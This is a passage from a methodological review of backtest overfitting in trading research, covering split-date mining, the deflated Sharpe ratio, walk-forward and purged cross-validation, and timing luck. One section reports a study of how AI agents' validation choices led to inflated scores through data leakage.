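Hansen and Timmermann applied their method to 1,020 monthly returns on the S&P 500, from 1926 to 2010. They compared a simple forecast, the average past return, with two regressions that each used a single predictor, and moved the start of the test from July 1934 to May 2002.

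The first predictor was the default spread, the difference in yield between medium-grade and top-grade corporate bonds. When the test started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-values were consistently below 5% to 10%. With earlier or later starts, the predictor failed. The smallest p-value, 3.4%, looks significant on its own, but it rises above 10% after correcting for the search over start dates.

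Good results across twenty years of test start dates can all come from a single favourable episode that every test includes. Here, all of the tests include the years after the 1973 oil shock, when earlier studies had found returns unusually predictable. Hansen and Timmermann found little evidence of predictability when the test started after the mid-1970s.

The second predictor was the dividend yield, which is the past year's dividends divided by the current share price. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1%, so it passed the corrected test. The evidence was strongest for the earliest and latest start dates.

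Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, extended the comparison to 21 predictors of the S&P 500's monthly excess return. Fifteen were traditional financial and economic variables, and six came from research on investor sentiment. For each predictor, they tried every split date that left at least 5% of the data on either side. The conclusion often depended on the date. The table shows six of the predictors, and its last two columns give p-values for tests that combine all the splits.

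| Predictor | Test start dates for which it beat the average past return | Mean test | Maximum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-to-price ratio | Until about 1973, then from the late 1990s to about 2002 | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Book-to-market ratio | Until about 1950, then briefly around 2000 | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Treasury bill rate | Until the early 1970s | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Default yield spread | Mid-1950s to mid-1960s | 28.9% | 23.0% |
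| Share of equity in new issues | Most dates outside the 1990s | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Dividend payout ratio | None | 93.3% | 85.0% |

Kolev and Karapandza recommend plotting the result for every possible split. Their graphs show the start of the test on the horizontal axis and plot both a p-value and the out-of-sample R-squared, which is the percentage reduction in squared error compared with using the average past return as the forecast. The two measures can disagree. For most start dates, the dividend-to-price ratio had a negative R-squared, meaning that it forecast worse than the average past return, but it was still a significant predictor overall. This is possible because the test statistic corrects for the noise from estimating an extra coefficient, while the forecasts a trader would have used still contain it.

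The mean test reduces each graph to the average of the test statistic over all splits, and the maximum test reduces it to the largest value. To find out how large these numbers get by chance, Kolev and Karapandza used a bootstrap to generate 9,999 artificial histories for each predictor. In these histories the predictor does not forecast returns, but it keeps its usual persistence and its correlation with current returns. They repeated the search over splits in every artificial history, so the thresholds account for split mining. Four of the 21 predictors passed at least one of the two tests at the 5% level.

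Searching over predictors as well as splits raises the threshold for significance further. For the dividend yield alone, the best split needed a statistic of 2.28 to be significant at the 5% level. For the best of all 21 predictors at its best split, the threshold was 3.21. The highest observed statistic was 2.83, which has a p-value of 16%. But the average statistic over all predictors and splits was too high to attribute to chance, with a p-value of 0.03%. This is evidence that at least one of the predictors forecasts returns, although the best single result is not convincing by itself.

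### The trouble with ready-made thresholds

Rossi and Inoue developed a similar method independently. They treat the size of the training window as a nuisance parameter, one that affects the test but is of no interest in itself. They compute a test statistic for every window size in a range, usually from 15% to 85% of the sample, and take either the largest value or the average. They publish tables of thresholds derived from theory. The method covers expanding, rolling and fixed training windows, and can also compare two models when neither is an extension of the other.

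Rossi and Inoue wanted to guard against missed predictability as well as false positives. A researcher who picks one window size arbitrarily may miss predictability that exists in only part of the sample. When Rossi and Inoue re-examined models of exchange rates using a properly corrected search over window sizes, they found much stronger evidence of predictability than earlier studies had.

The published thresholds are less reliable for persistent predictors, whose value this month is close to last month's. The dividend-to-price ratio is an extreme case. When share prices jump, returns are high and the ratio falls in the same month, so surprises in the two have a correlation of −0.98. This combination distorts regression estimates even in long samples. Kolev and Karapandza simulated 10,000 histories of 1,020 months with a predictor that behaves like this ratio but is useless for forecasting.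 At a nominal 5% level, the tests gave these rates of false positives:

| Test | Average over splits | Largest over splits |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi and Inoue, published thresholds | 9.8% | 13.3% |
| Kolev and Karapandza, bootstrap thresholds | 5.5% | 6.4% |

Kolev and Karapandza argue that Hansen and Timmermann's thresholds have the same weakness of ignoring persistence. This matters for the dividend yield, the one predictor that passed. It is essentially the dividend-to-price ratio in the table of six predictors, where the maximum test gives it a p-value of 5.1%. The two studies use different test statistics, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the evidence looks much weaker than a smallest p-value below 0.1% suggests.

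None of these thresholds applies directly to a machine-learning backtest. They concern the squared forecast errors of linear regressions, while a Sharpe ratio also depends on position sizes, volatility and trading costs. A regression re-estimated every month makes the same forecast for March 2015 whatever the split date, whereas a neural network trained once, on the data before the split, may forecast that month differently for every split. The network's results at neighbouring splits are then less alike, which gives a researcher searching across split dates more independent chances to find a good result, so a threshold of 1.3% is probably too lenient.

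A bootstrap could provide the right threshold, but it would require retraining the network for every split in every artificial history. With 81 splits and 999 histories, that is about 81,000 training runs, which is practical only for small models.

### Deflating the best Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado is cheaper to calculate. It applies the probabilistic Sharpe ratio to the best of $N$ trials, but replaces the benchmark of zero with the highest ratio that $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to produce. If $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, that benchmark is approximately

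$$SR_0=\sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N e}\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $e\approx2.718$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then $PSR(SR_0)$, with both ratios measured on the same time scale.

Suppose the best of several strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 in a two-year test, with roughly normal daily returns. Sharpe ratios of worthless strategies would have a standard deviation of about 0.71 in such a test. If the trials are independent, the correction works out as follows:

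| Number of trials | Expected best ratio without skill | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 71% |
| 100 | 1.79 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 13% |

The strategy easily passes the usual 95% threshold if it was the only trial. It fails if it was the best of ten trials, and if it was the best of 100, it does worse than the best result expected from 100 worthless strategies.

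When the trials are split dates, $N$ should be smaller than the number of dates tried, because the test windows overlap. In the example with tests of one to five years, the 13% chance of a false positive is the same as for 2.7 independent tests. Bailey and López de Prado approximate the number of independent trials as $\bar\rho+(1-\bar\rho)M$ for $M$ trials with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$. The five results have an average correlation of 0.69, so the formula gives 2.2. The correction should therefore be stricter than for one trial but less strict than for five. If the researcher retrains the model for each split, the results are less correlated and $N$ should be higher.

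The formula also uses one variance for all trials, even when their tests differ in length. Sharpe ratios vary more in short tests, so the highest one tends to come from the shortest window. Comparing t-statistics instead corrects for this.

The correction also depends on counting every trial. Twenty models tested at five split dates make up to 100 trials, even if the final report mentions only one model and one date. A researcher also can't count the splits that other people tried before one became customary. The probability of backtest overfitting, a related measure, is based instead on how consistently the winning strategy performs across many divisions of the data.

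### Does splitting the data waste it?

A more basic objection is that splitting the data throws evidence away. Three years after their work on split mining, Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, showed how this happens. A Wald statistic measures how strongly a set of data suggests that a regression coefficient differs from zero. For a regression with $q$ extra predictors and constant error variance, the forecasting test is, in large samples, equivalent to

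$$T(\rho)\approx W_{\text{all}}-W_{\text{train}}+q\log\rho,$$

where $W_{\text{all}}$ is the Wald statistic for the whole sample and $W_{\text{train}}$ is the one for the data before the split. The test therefore subtracts the evidence in the training data from the total. Someone who only wants to know whether a predictor is related to returns would do better to use $W_{\text{all}}$. According to Hansen and Timmermann, splitting at 75% of the sample instead of 25% costs as much power as discarding 42% of the data.

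They also give two reasons to split the sample even though doing so reduces the test's statistical power. First, the relation may be real but so weak that the errors in estimating it outweigh the benefit to a trader, and a test on later data measures the combined effect. Second, a researcher who compares many models is less likely to find spurious evidence on later data than on the data used to fit them.

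For simple regressions, the objection is partly right. Kolev and Karapandza found that the results of ordinary full-sample tests mostly matched those of their own tests, which combine all splits. The results differed most for net equity expansion, a measure of how much new stock companies issue. Its p-value was 2% in the full-sample test, but 47% in the mean test and 33% in the maximum test.

The objection is much weaker for neural networks. No standard full-sample test replaces a hold-out period for them, because a flexible network can fit the noise in its training data almost perfectly, so its performance on that data is a poor guide to how it would trade afterwards. Testing only on the hold-out period still reduces statistical power, which is a reason to prefer an early split when the model works well enough with less training data.

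### Is known history ever unseen?

Even when the split date is fixed in advance, the researcher already knows what happened in the test period. Someone who designs a strategy in 2026 knows that stocks recovered quickly from the crash of March 2020 and that large technology companies did well. That knowledge can influence the choice of assets, signals and risk limits, even if the model never trains on those years.

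Valeyre (2026) writes in *Breaking the Trend* that one reason for not using a hold-out period is that the split date can be chosen after seeing the results. Valeyre, who works at an investment firm, used simulated trades in 73 futures from 1990 to 2023 to test a formula that predicts how a trend-following strategy's Sharpe ratio depends on the speed of its signal. Valeyre fitted the formula's two parameters to nine Sharpe ratios measured over the whole period, and the formula explained 98% of the variation between them.

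Valeyre argues that practitioners do not regard a period from already available history as truly out of sample. Only live trading performance after the model is fixed is fully protected against selection. Valeyre adds that trends have weakened over time, so splitting the data would mainly have tested whether their strength stayed constant, with noisier measurements. Instead of using a hold-out period, Valeyre relies on the fact that other researchers published the formula in 2014, before Valeyre's measurements.

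That safeguard is useful but incomplete. Valeyre acknowledges that the parameters were fitted in sample, and more than two-thirds of the data come from before 2014, when trend-following was already well known. The formula's developers did not use these 73 futures, but they could have known that trend-following had been profitable in that period.

A hold-out period from known history can still help detect that a network has memorised noise in its training data, even if the researcher knows what happened in the test years. Live trading gives better protection, but it may take years to show that even a good strategy works. Live records can also be selected after the fact, since a firm can launch ten strategies and advertise the one that survives.

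Researchers can get some of the same protection without trading by publishing the code, the trading rule and the split date, and then testing the strategy on data that arrive afterwards. They also need to fix the end date of the test in advance. Otherwise they could stop after a good month, which would inflate the Sharpe ratio just as choosing the split date after seeing the results can.

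## Walk-forward testing

A single split date gives one test of one fitted model. Walk-forward testing uses a series of split dates that move forward through the data:

1. Choose an initial training window, such as the first 500 trading days.
2. Fit the candidate models on it, compare them on a validation window that follows, and pick one.
3. Leave a short gap, so that the training data do not overlap with the test.
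4. Trade with the chosen model, without changing it, through a test block of perhaps 125 days, and record the daily returns.
5. Move all the windows forward by the length of the test block, then fit and select again. The days just tested can now serve as training or validation data.
6. Repeat until the data run out, join the returns of all the test blocks in date order, and calculate the Sharpe ratio of the joined series.

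The joined test periods usually cover several market regimes, while a single short test might cover only one. Refitting the model before each period also keeps it current. A model fitted once in 2015 and tested until 2025 is ten years out of date by the end, and few traders would use a model that old.

The Sharpe ratio of the joined test-period returns measures the retraining procedure, not any single model. If a developer retrains every year for ten years, ten models each contribute one year of returns. The model the developer would trade with next is most like the last of these, which produced only one of the ten years.

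### Expanding and rolling windows

Step 5 can use an expanding training window, which keeps the oldest days, or a rolling one, which drops them. With a 500-day initial window and 125-day blocks, the fourth model trains on 875 days if the window expands and 500 if it rolls. Choosing between them means balancing more data against more relevant data, as when choosing the length of any training window.

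Rolling windows also make the folds easier to compare. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* uses them so that every model has the same amount of training data. With an expanding window, a better result in a late fold could come from a more favourable market or from a model trained on more data.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, combined the two in an influential design for forecasting US stock returns. They refitted their models once a year, because monthly refitting would have taken too much computing and most of their signals changed only annually. The training window expanded by a year each time, while the validation window stayed 12 years long and rolled forward:

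| Test year | Training window | Validation window |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1957–1974 | 1975–1986 |
| 1988 | 1957–1975 | 1976–1987 |
| 2016 | 1957–2003 | 2004–2015 |

The fitted models changed substantially over the 30 test years. One linear method, which discards inputs that add little, typically kept fewer than five inputs in the first ten years and between 20 and 40 after 2000. A single split at the end of 1986 would have tested only the model with few inputs.

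Although the models were refitted annually, their training data always ended 12 years before the test year. The 2008 financial crisis influenced the choice of settings from 2009 on, but it was never in the data used to fit the models' parameters. The first test year, 1987, has become something of a convention. Barendse and Cheng also use it, as do Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach.

Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, compare expanding and rolling windows on identical test days. They forecast the volatility of eleven US stocks, not their returns, so the study has no Sharpe ratios. They use the first 252 days of usable data to choose the models' settings and another 63 to calibrate a combined forecast, with a gap after each. They then divide the remaining days into five nearly equal blocks and refit the models once before each block. For one-day forecasts of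 Apple's volatility, the design looks like this:

| Test block | Training days, expanding | Training days, rolling | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 252 | 1,034 |
| 2 | 1,350 | 252 | 1,034 |
| 3 | 2,384 | 252 | 1,035 |
| 4 | 3,419 | 252 | 1,034 |
| 5 | 4,453 | 252 | 1,035 |

The first block runs from 17 June 2002 to 24 July 2006, and the last ends on 29 December 2022. Each fitted model is therefore used for about four years.

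A useful baseline that needs no training is to forecast that volatility will stay at its latest known value. This forecast had the lowest error in 12 of 33 combinations of stock and forecast horizon when the competing models used expanding windows, and in 31 of 33 when they used rolling windows. The one year of data in each rolling window was evidently too little for those models. But volatility is far more persistent than returns, so a long history may be less useful for a trading signal.

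The expanding models were also weak at the start. In the 22-day forecasts for Johnson & Johnson, the regression's coefficients on past volatility added up to 0.61 in the first fold, which had 337 training days, and to between 0.98 and 0.99 in the other four. A sum near one means the model expects volatility to persist, which it usually does. Lis and colleagues suggest that such unstable early fits may explain why the regression had a higher average error than the no-change forecast at this horizon. In a trading backtest, poor early models would lower the joined Sharpe ratio even if the procedure worked well once it had enough data.

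In walk-forward testing, only the parts of a model that the developer refits stay current. Lis and colleagues chose settings such as decision-tree depth once, on the first 252 days, and kept them for the next two decades. They point out that settings chosen in an early market may not remain the best.

### Moving the first test date

In an expanding-window backtest with a fixed retraining schedule, the first test date matters much less than the split date in a single train/test split. *Asset allocation using a Markov process of clustered efficient frontier coefficients states* groups past months into a few market states, estimates how likely each state is to come next, and weights its portfolios accordingly. It refits this model every month on all the data so far. The model that trades in March 2010 uses data up to February 2010, whether the test began in 2000 or in 2008. Starting the test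 in 2008 instead of 2000 therefore removes the 2000–2007 returns and leaves later returns unchanged.

The study ran both versions on six US mutual funds, with data from 1990 to 2022. The Sharpe ratios were:

| Portfolio | Test from 2000 | Test from 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with four market states | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Equal weights in the six funds | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| S&P 500 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Dropping the first eight years of the 23-year test changed the model's Sharpe ratio by only 0.07. Chance alone would produce changes with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the study argues that the start date has little effect on the model's performance. But the model's lead over the S&P 500 fell from 0.31 to 0.09, even though its trades from 2008 on were the same. Most of the lead came from the dropped years, which included the collapse of technology stocks. The weighted-average formula for overlapping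 tests gives a Sharpe ratio for those eight years of about 0.8 for the model and close to zero for the index.

The later trades stay the same only if nothing else depends on the first test date. The study used four market states, based on a diagram of the initial training data, which ended in 1999. A developer starting the test in 2008 would have had eight more years of data in that diagram and might have chosen a different number. In the test from 2008, the Sharpe ratio was 0.62 with three states and 0.51 with five.

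In the five-block design of Lis and colleagues, moving the start of the first block also moves every later retraining date, because the design divides whatever remains after the initial window into five equal parts. Starting the first block 250 days later would delay the next four retraining dates by 200, 150, 100 and 50 days, so most of the forecasts would come from different fitted models.

### The joined ratio and the separate folds

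A joined Sharpe ratio can hide large differences between folds. For $K$ folds of equal length, with annual volatilities $\sigma_k$ and Sharpe ratios $SR_k$, it is approximately

$$SR_{\text{joined}}\approx\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k\,SR_k}{\sqrt{K\sum_k \sigma_k^2}}.$$

More volatile folds have more weight in the Sharpe ratio of the joined returns. Three equally volatile folds with ratios of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have a joined ratio of 0.6, and so do folds with ratios of 2.4, −0.1 and −0.5, but an investor would have much more reason to expect the first strategy to work next year.

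Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, provides a real example. The strategy trades PepsiCo against Coca-Cola. When the gap between the two share prices is unusually wide, it buys the relatively cheap share and shorts the other, and it closes the position when the gap narrows. Graziano chose the thresholds for opening and closing trades on two years of data, tested them on the following year, and repeated this three times:

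| Test year | Sharpe ratio | Profit on $100,000 | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.14 | $13,794 | 12 |
| 2021 | −0.07 | −$391 | 1 |
| 2022 | −0.50 | −$2,796 | 1 |
| Joined | 0.64 | | 14 |

All the profit behind the joined ratio of 0.64 came from 2020. The three separate ratios average only 0.52. The joined ratio is higher because 2020 was also the strategy's most volatile year of the three. If the test had started a year later, it would have had only two folds, and both would have lost money.

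Graziano links the good year to the market turmoil at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the gap between the two shares widened and narrowed quickly. In a separate backtest, with one pair of thresholds chosen for the whole of 2018–2023, removing the pandemic months cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.67 to 0.28. These ratios are based on nine and eight trades, so they are very imprecise.

The strategy then failed in a final test from 2023 on. It opened one position, never reached the threshold for closing it, and lost about $28,000. The walk-forward test had retrained only the thresholds, so the formula for the normal gap between the shares still came from 2013–2018 data. That formula multiplied Coca-Cola's price by 1.66. When re-estimated on the final test period, the coefficient was −0.24. The change of sign suggests that the old relation between the shares no longer held, although one trade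 cannot prove why the strategy failed.

### One model tested over 22, 241 and 500 days

In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, Chi-Sheng Chen and five co-authors re-test their own trading model, a neural network that contains a small simulated quantum circuit. Each day, the model uses recent prices and trading volumes to rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks, and the strategy buys the top 200 and shorts the bottom 200.

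Their earlier paper reported an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.54 for the model, about 72% above that of the best conventional model. That test covered only 22 trading days, 9% of those available, because the circuit was slow to simulate. The published code also left out the annual scaling, which would have made the ratio for the same 22 days 5.2. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 22 days is about 3.4, so neither figure is much evidence of the model's performance.

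Chen's team first re-scored the old model's saved predictions on 241 days, from December 2020 to December 2021. The Sharpe ratio was 1.80, still the highest of nine models, but its 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 3.79. The model was also the least accurate of the nine at ranking stocks overall, so its high return looks more like luck.

Chen's team then built a walk-forward test with four folds. Each model trained on 500 days, used the next 60 for validation, skipped 20 and traded for 125. The four trading periods together covered 500 days, from June 2019 to August 2021. The team also corrected an error in the earlier data, where the code had adjusted prices for stock splits in the wrong direction and created false daily returns of up to 2,300%.

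The quantum model's joined Sharpe ratio was −0.09, with an interval from −1.27 to 1.04. The drop from 1.80 reflects changes in the data and the fitted models as well as the longer test. To find out whether the circuit contributed anything, Chen's team compared the model with a copy whose circuit kept its random initial parameters, which scored −0.10, and a network with no circuit, which scored −0.01. Training the circuit made almost no difference, and the network without a circuit did no worse.

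The test included eleven models, each trained with five seeds, for 55 runs per fold. In the second fold, which covered the 2020 market recovery, 51 of the 55 runs had a negative Sharpe ratio, while 52 had a positive one in the third. Over the full 500 days, by contrast, the eleven models' Sharpe ratios differed by at most 0.60.

Chen's team conclude that the test period and the random draw of training examples matter on this task, while the architecture does not. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because chance can help or hurt different models together in the same test block, just as it can different seeds. The quantum model's daily returns had correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 with those of the conventional neural networks. The counts show that the models did well and badly in the same periods, but not whether the cause was chance or a change in the market.

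The Sharpe ratio also depended on the random seed, which selected a model's 60,000 training examples from about 190,000. Within one fold, a single model's Sharpe ratio differed by up to 4.39 between its best and worst seeds.

Chen's team had also set aside a hold-out period of 135 days, from December 2021 to June 2022, and they repeated the walk-forward test on 2,000 US stocks with five folds. These are the Sharpe ratios before trading costs for six of the models:

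| Model | Tokyo, 500 days | Tokyo hold-out, 135 days | US, 625 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with trained circuit | −0.09 | 1.49 | −1.46 |
| Network with untrained circuit | −0.10 | 1.51 | −1.46 |
| Network without circuit | −0.01 | 1.83 | −1.44 |
| Transformer | 0.11 | 0.68 | −1.16 |
| LSTM | −0.50 | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Boosted trees | −0.42 | 0.49 | −0.67 |

All nine models tested on the hold-out period made money there but lost money in the US. Testing only on the hold-out would have given a Sharpe ratio of about 1.5 for the quantum model. The 135 days are too few to show that this was more than luck, and a round-trip trading cost of 0.10% would have turned every model's profit into a loss. The trained and untrained circuits differed by no more than 0.02 in all three tests, although the level of each varied much more from test to test.

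The ranking of the other models was not stable. The Transformer ranked first of the nine in the Tokyo walk-forward test but sixth on the hold-out. Chen's team had also run the networks on the hold-out two months earlier, with a version of the code they did not save, and the Transformer came first. Between the two runs, a model's Sharpe ratio changed by as much as 1.66 on the hold-out, compared with at most 0.25 on the 500-day Tokyo test. The Tokyo test, which was longer and used four separately trained models per seed, gave steadier results, though it also covered a different period.

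The paper also lists eight changes that Chen's team made to the analysis after seeing results, including extra models and corrected statistical tests. A walk-forward design does not prevent such changes, so readers need a list like this to judge how much freedom the researchers used.

### Retraining dates and timing luck

A walk-forward test requires choosing how often to retrain and when to start. The designs described here retrain every month, every 125 trading days, every year or about every four years. Even with the block length fixed, the starting day is often arbitrary. The four Tokyo folds need 1,080 of the 1,161 days available before the hold-out, so the whole schedule could have started up to 81 days later, which would have changed the days on which every model trained.

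Investment researchers have studied a similar problem with rebalancing, which means trading a portfolio back to its target weights. Newfound Research's *Rebalance Timing Luck* reports that Hoffstein, Sibears and Faber define timing luck as the standard deviation of returns between portfolios that follow identical rules but rebalance on different dates. They studied a portfolio of 60% US stocks and 40% government bonds, rebalanced once a year from 1922 to 2018. LeCompte reports that it earned 8.49% a year when rebalanced in May and 8.27% when rebalanced in October. Their statistical tests gave no reason to expect one date to outperform another in future.

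The effect is larger for strategies that replace many of their holdings. Newfound Research's *The Dumb Timing Luck of Smart Beta* (2019) puts timing luck at 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on investment style, for portfolios of 100 stocks rebalanced twice a year. At a volatility of 16%, that changes the Sharpe ratio by 0.06 to 0.25. In a replication of one index of cheap stocks, the choice of rebalancing schedule changed the return by more than 40 percentage points in some calendar years.

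Comparisons between strategies can be more reliable than the individual results if all the strategies use the same dates. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) tests portfolio models that rebalance every 21 trading days, so they could start on any of 21 days. Every model's performance varied across the seven starting days tested, but comparisons between models of the same class hardly changed. A strategy and its benchmark should therefore rebalance on the same dates where possible, because a difference in their Sharpe ratios may otherwise come from the choice of dates.

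The usual remedy for timing luck is to divide the money among several copies of the strategy with staggered schedules. Hoffstein, Sibears and Faber find that $N$ equally weighted copies reduce it to about $1/N$ of its original size. *The Tranching Dilemma* (Zarattini and Pagani, 2025) found the same pattern in a strategy that each month picks the 100 stocks with the strongest past returns from 1,000 heavily traded ones. CXO Advisory gives the test period as 1991 to 2024.

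The same remedy can be applied to retraining. A developer who retrains once a year could run four versions, retrained in January, April, July and October, and hold the average of their positions:

$$w_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_t^{(j)}.$$

Suppose the four versions have Sharpe ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 over the same five years. A developer who tried all four and reported the best would claim 0.8. If the versions are equally volatile and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the combined strategy has a ratio of 0.57, slightly above their average of 0.55 because combining them cancels some of the risk.

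Staggering the retraining dates multiplies the computing time by the number of versions, and the spread in the versions' results shows how much those dates matter. Staggering does not reduce the effect of luck in the test period, because all four versions trade through the same five years.

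## Testing on many splits, including splits out of time order

A walk-forward test never tests the days in its first training window. With twelve years of data and an initial window of four years, a third of the history goes untested. It also tests each remaining day with only one fitted model. Cross-validation tests the whole history. The researcher divides the history into blocks, holds out one or more of them, trains a model on the rest, and repeats this until every block has been tested. The model tested on a middle block has therefore trained on later years as well as earlier ones.

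Nobody could have traded a model trained on data from after the test period, but researchers have several reasons to test one. They may want to know whether a relation between signals and returns holds in years the model was not fitted to, and later years can help answer that question as well as earlier ones. Every model trains on about the same amount of data, whereas the first models in a walk-forward test may have very little. The training data usually include several regimes, so the result depends less on market conditions just before the test. Holding out different combinations of blocks also tests each block several times, which gives a set of Sharpe ratios instead of one.

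Cross-validation has no single split date for a researcher to choose, although the number of blocks and their boundaries are still open to choice.

### Purging and embargo

Training on both sides of a test block leaks information at both edges. Suppose a model uses averages over the past 20 trading days to forecast the return over the next five, and the test block runs from Monday 4 March to Friday 15 March 2024 on the US stock market. The test targets cover the returns from 5 to 22 March. The target for a training observation dated 29 February covers 1 to 7 March, so three of its five daily returns are also in test targets.

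Purging removes every training observation whose target overlaps a test target. An embargo removes further observations after the test block, because their inputs still contain returns from the test period. López de Prado described both in the 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. In this example they work as follows:

| Dates in 2024 | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 February | Training | Targets end by 4 March |
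| 27 February to 1 March | Purged | Targets include returns from 5 March on |
| 4 to 15 March | Test | |
| 18 to 21 March | Purged | Targets include returns up to 22 March |
| 22 March to 19 April | Embargo | 20-day inputs include returns up to 22 March |
| From 22 April | Training | Inputs start on 25 March |

Testing on these ten days takes 28 days out of the training data, which is wasteful for such a short block but would hardly matter for a two-year block. An input that averages a year of returns would need an embargo of about a year to remove all overlap. López de Prado considers an embargo of 1% of the observations often sufficient. In a twelve-year history that is about 30 days, so some overlap in slow-moving inputs usually remains.

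A chronological split needs only the purge before the test, since no training data follow it.

### Random validation days in Everesteer's tests

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, measured how far this kind of leak can inflate a score. They work at Everesteer, which runs a forecasting platform. They asked AI agents running on four of Anthropic's Claude models to build models that rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over 20 trading days. The agents saw neither contract names nor dates, and most prompts let them decide how to validate their models. They then compared the validation score each agent reported with its model's score over four later years, for which the agents did not have the outcomes. The score is a rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and a typical model scored a little over 0.1 on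 the later years.

In 26 of the 28 runs where the agent validated its model on randomly chosen days, the reported score was more than 0.2 above the model's later score. In the 115 runs that validated on days in time order, the median of the reported score minus the later score was −0.009, and all but three agents reported roughly the score their models later got. Most of this contrast comes from the same leak that shuffling causes, which is severe here because the 20-day targets of neighbouring days share 19 daily returns.

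The agents chose their own validation methods, so those that picked random days may have been less careful in other ways too. Sonnet 5.5 picked random days in 18 of 35 runs on seven of the prompts, Opus 5.5 in five, and Fable 5.1 in none. But general carelessness is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap, and several of the Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak themselves and kept neighbouring days apart.

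Under one prompt, agents had to hold out groups of days with a gap around them, which is a form of purging and embargo. None of these agents reported a score more than 0.049 above its later score, which suggests that cross-validation can avoid inflated scores when it keeps neighbouring days apart. But the prompt also required ridge regression, a linear method that cannot easily memorise single days, while agents with a free choice nearly always used boosted trees. The result therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the gap.

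In Everesteer's own data, Bencsik and colleagues left out 41 trading days between the training data and the first day they scored, which is longer than the 21 trading days it takes for a target to be fully known. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a six-month record of two groups of trading agents, also recommends holding out whole windows of time and never using random splits.

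These scores are correlations, so they cannot be converted into an amount by which random validation days would inflate a Sharpe ratio.

### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation holds out every possible combination of a fixed number of blocks. With $N$ blocks and $k$ held out at a time, the number of splits and the number of complete test paths are

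$$\text{splits}=\binom{N}{k},\qquad \text{paths}=\frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}.$$

Suppose a developer divides data from 2014 to 2025 into six two-year blocks, numbered from block 1 (2014–2015) to block 6 (2024–2025). Holding out two blocks at a time gives 15 splits. For each split, the developer trains a model on the other four blocks, after purging and embargo, and records its daily returns in the two held-out blocks.

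Each block is in the test set of five splits, once with each of the other blocks, so the developer has five series of returns for every block. Taking one series for each block and joining them in date order gives a path, which is a simulated track record for the whole of 2014–2025. The 30 series make five paths. In the table, "2+5" means that the returns come from the model trained without blocks 2 and 5:

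| Path | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+2 | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 1+5 | 1+6 |
| 2 | 1+3 | 2+3 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 2+5 | 2+6 |
| 3 | 1+4 | 2+4 | 3+4 | 3+4 | 3+5 | 3+6 |
| 4 | 1+5 | 2+5 | 3+5 | 4+5 | 4+5 | 4+6 |
| 5 | 1+6 | 2+6 | 3+6 | 4+6 | 5+6 | 5+6 |

The developer then computes a Sharpe ratio for each path and reports all five. The split that holds out blocks 5 and 6 is the ordinary chronological split at the end of 2021, and it supplies the last two entries of path 5. In 24 of the 30 entries, across all 15 splits, the model trained on years after the block it traded in.

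The paths are far from independent. Like runs with different seeds, they all cover the same days, so the same luck affects all of them. The models are also similar, because any two models tested on the same block share three of their four training blocks. If the paths' returns have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the five paths reduces the standard error of a twelve-year Sharpe ratio only from about 0.29 to 0.28. The five Sharpe ratios would have a standard deviation of only about 0.09. A developer who uses that spread as the uncertainty about the strategy's true Sharpe ratio would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about three.

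*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports a similar error with individual trades. Confidence intervals based on single positions were about 2.5 times too narrow, because positions opened on the same day share the same market moves.

More blocks give more paths without adding any market history. Ten blocks with two held out give 45 splits and nine paths, but require three times as much training as the six-block design. The spread between paths still shows how much the result depends on which years the model trained on. If the six-block design's five Sharpe ratios ran from −0.2 to 1.1, the model would be too sensitive to its training data for any single split to be a reliable guide.

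### The probability of backtest overfitting

Combinatorial purged cross-validation measures how well one trading method performs. Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, asked how reliable it is to choose the best of several strategies by their past results. Their procedure, called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, has six steps:

1. Record the daily returns of every candidate strategy over the same period.
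2. Divide the period into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Use half of the blocks for selection and the other half for testing. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each division, find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection half.
5. Rank that strategy among all the candidates in the testing half.
6. Calculate the share of divisions in which the selected strategy ranked in the lower half of the candidates. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

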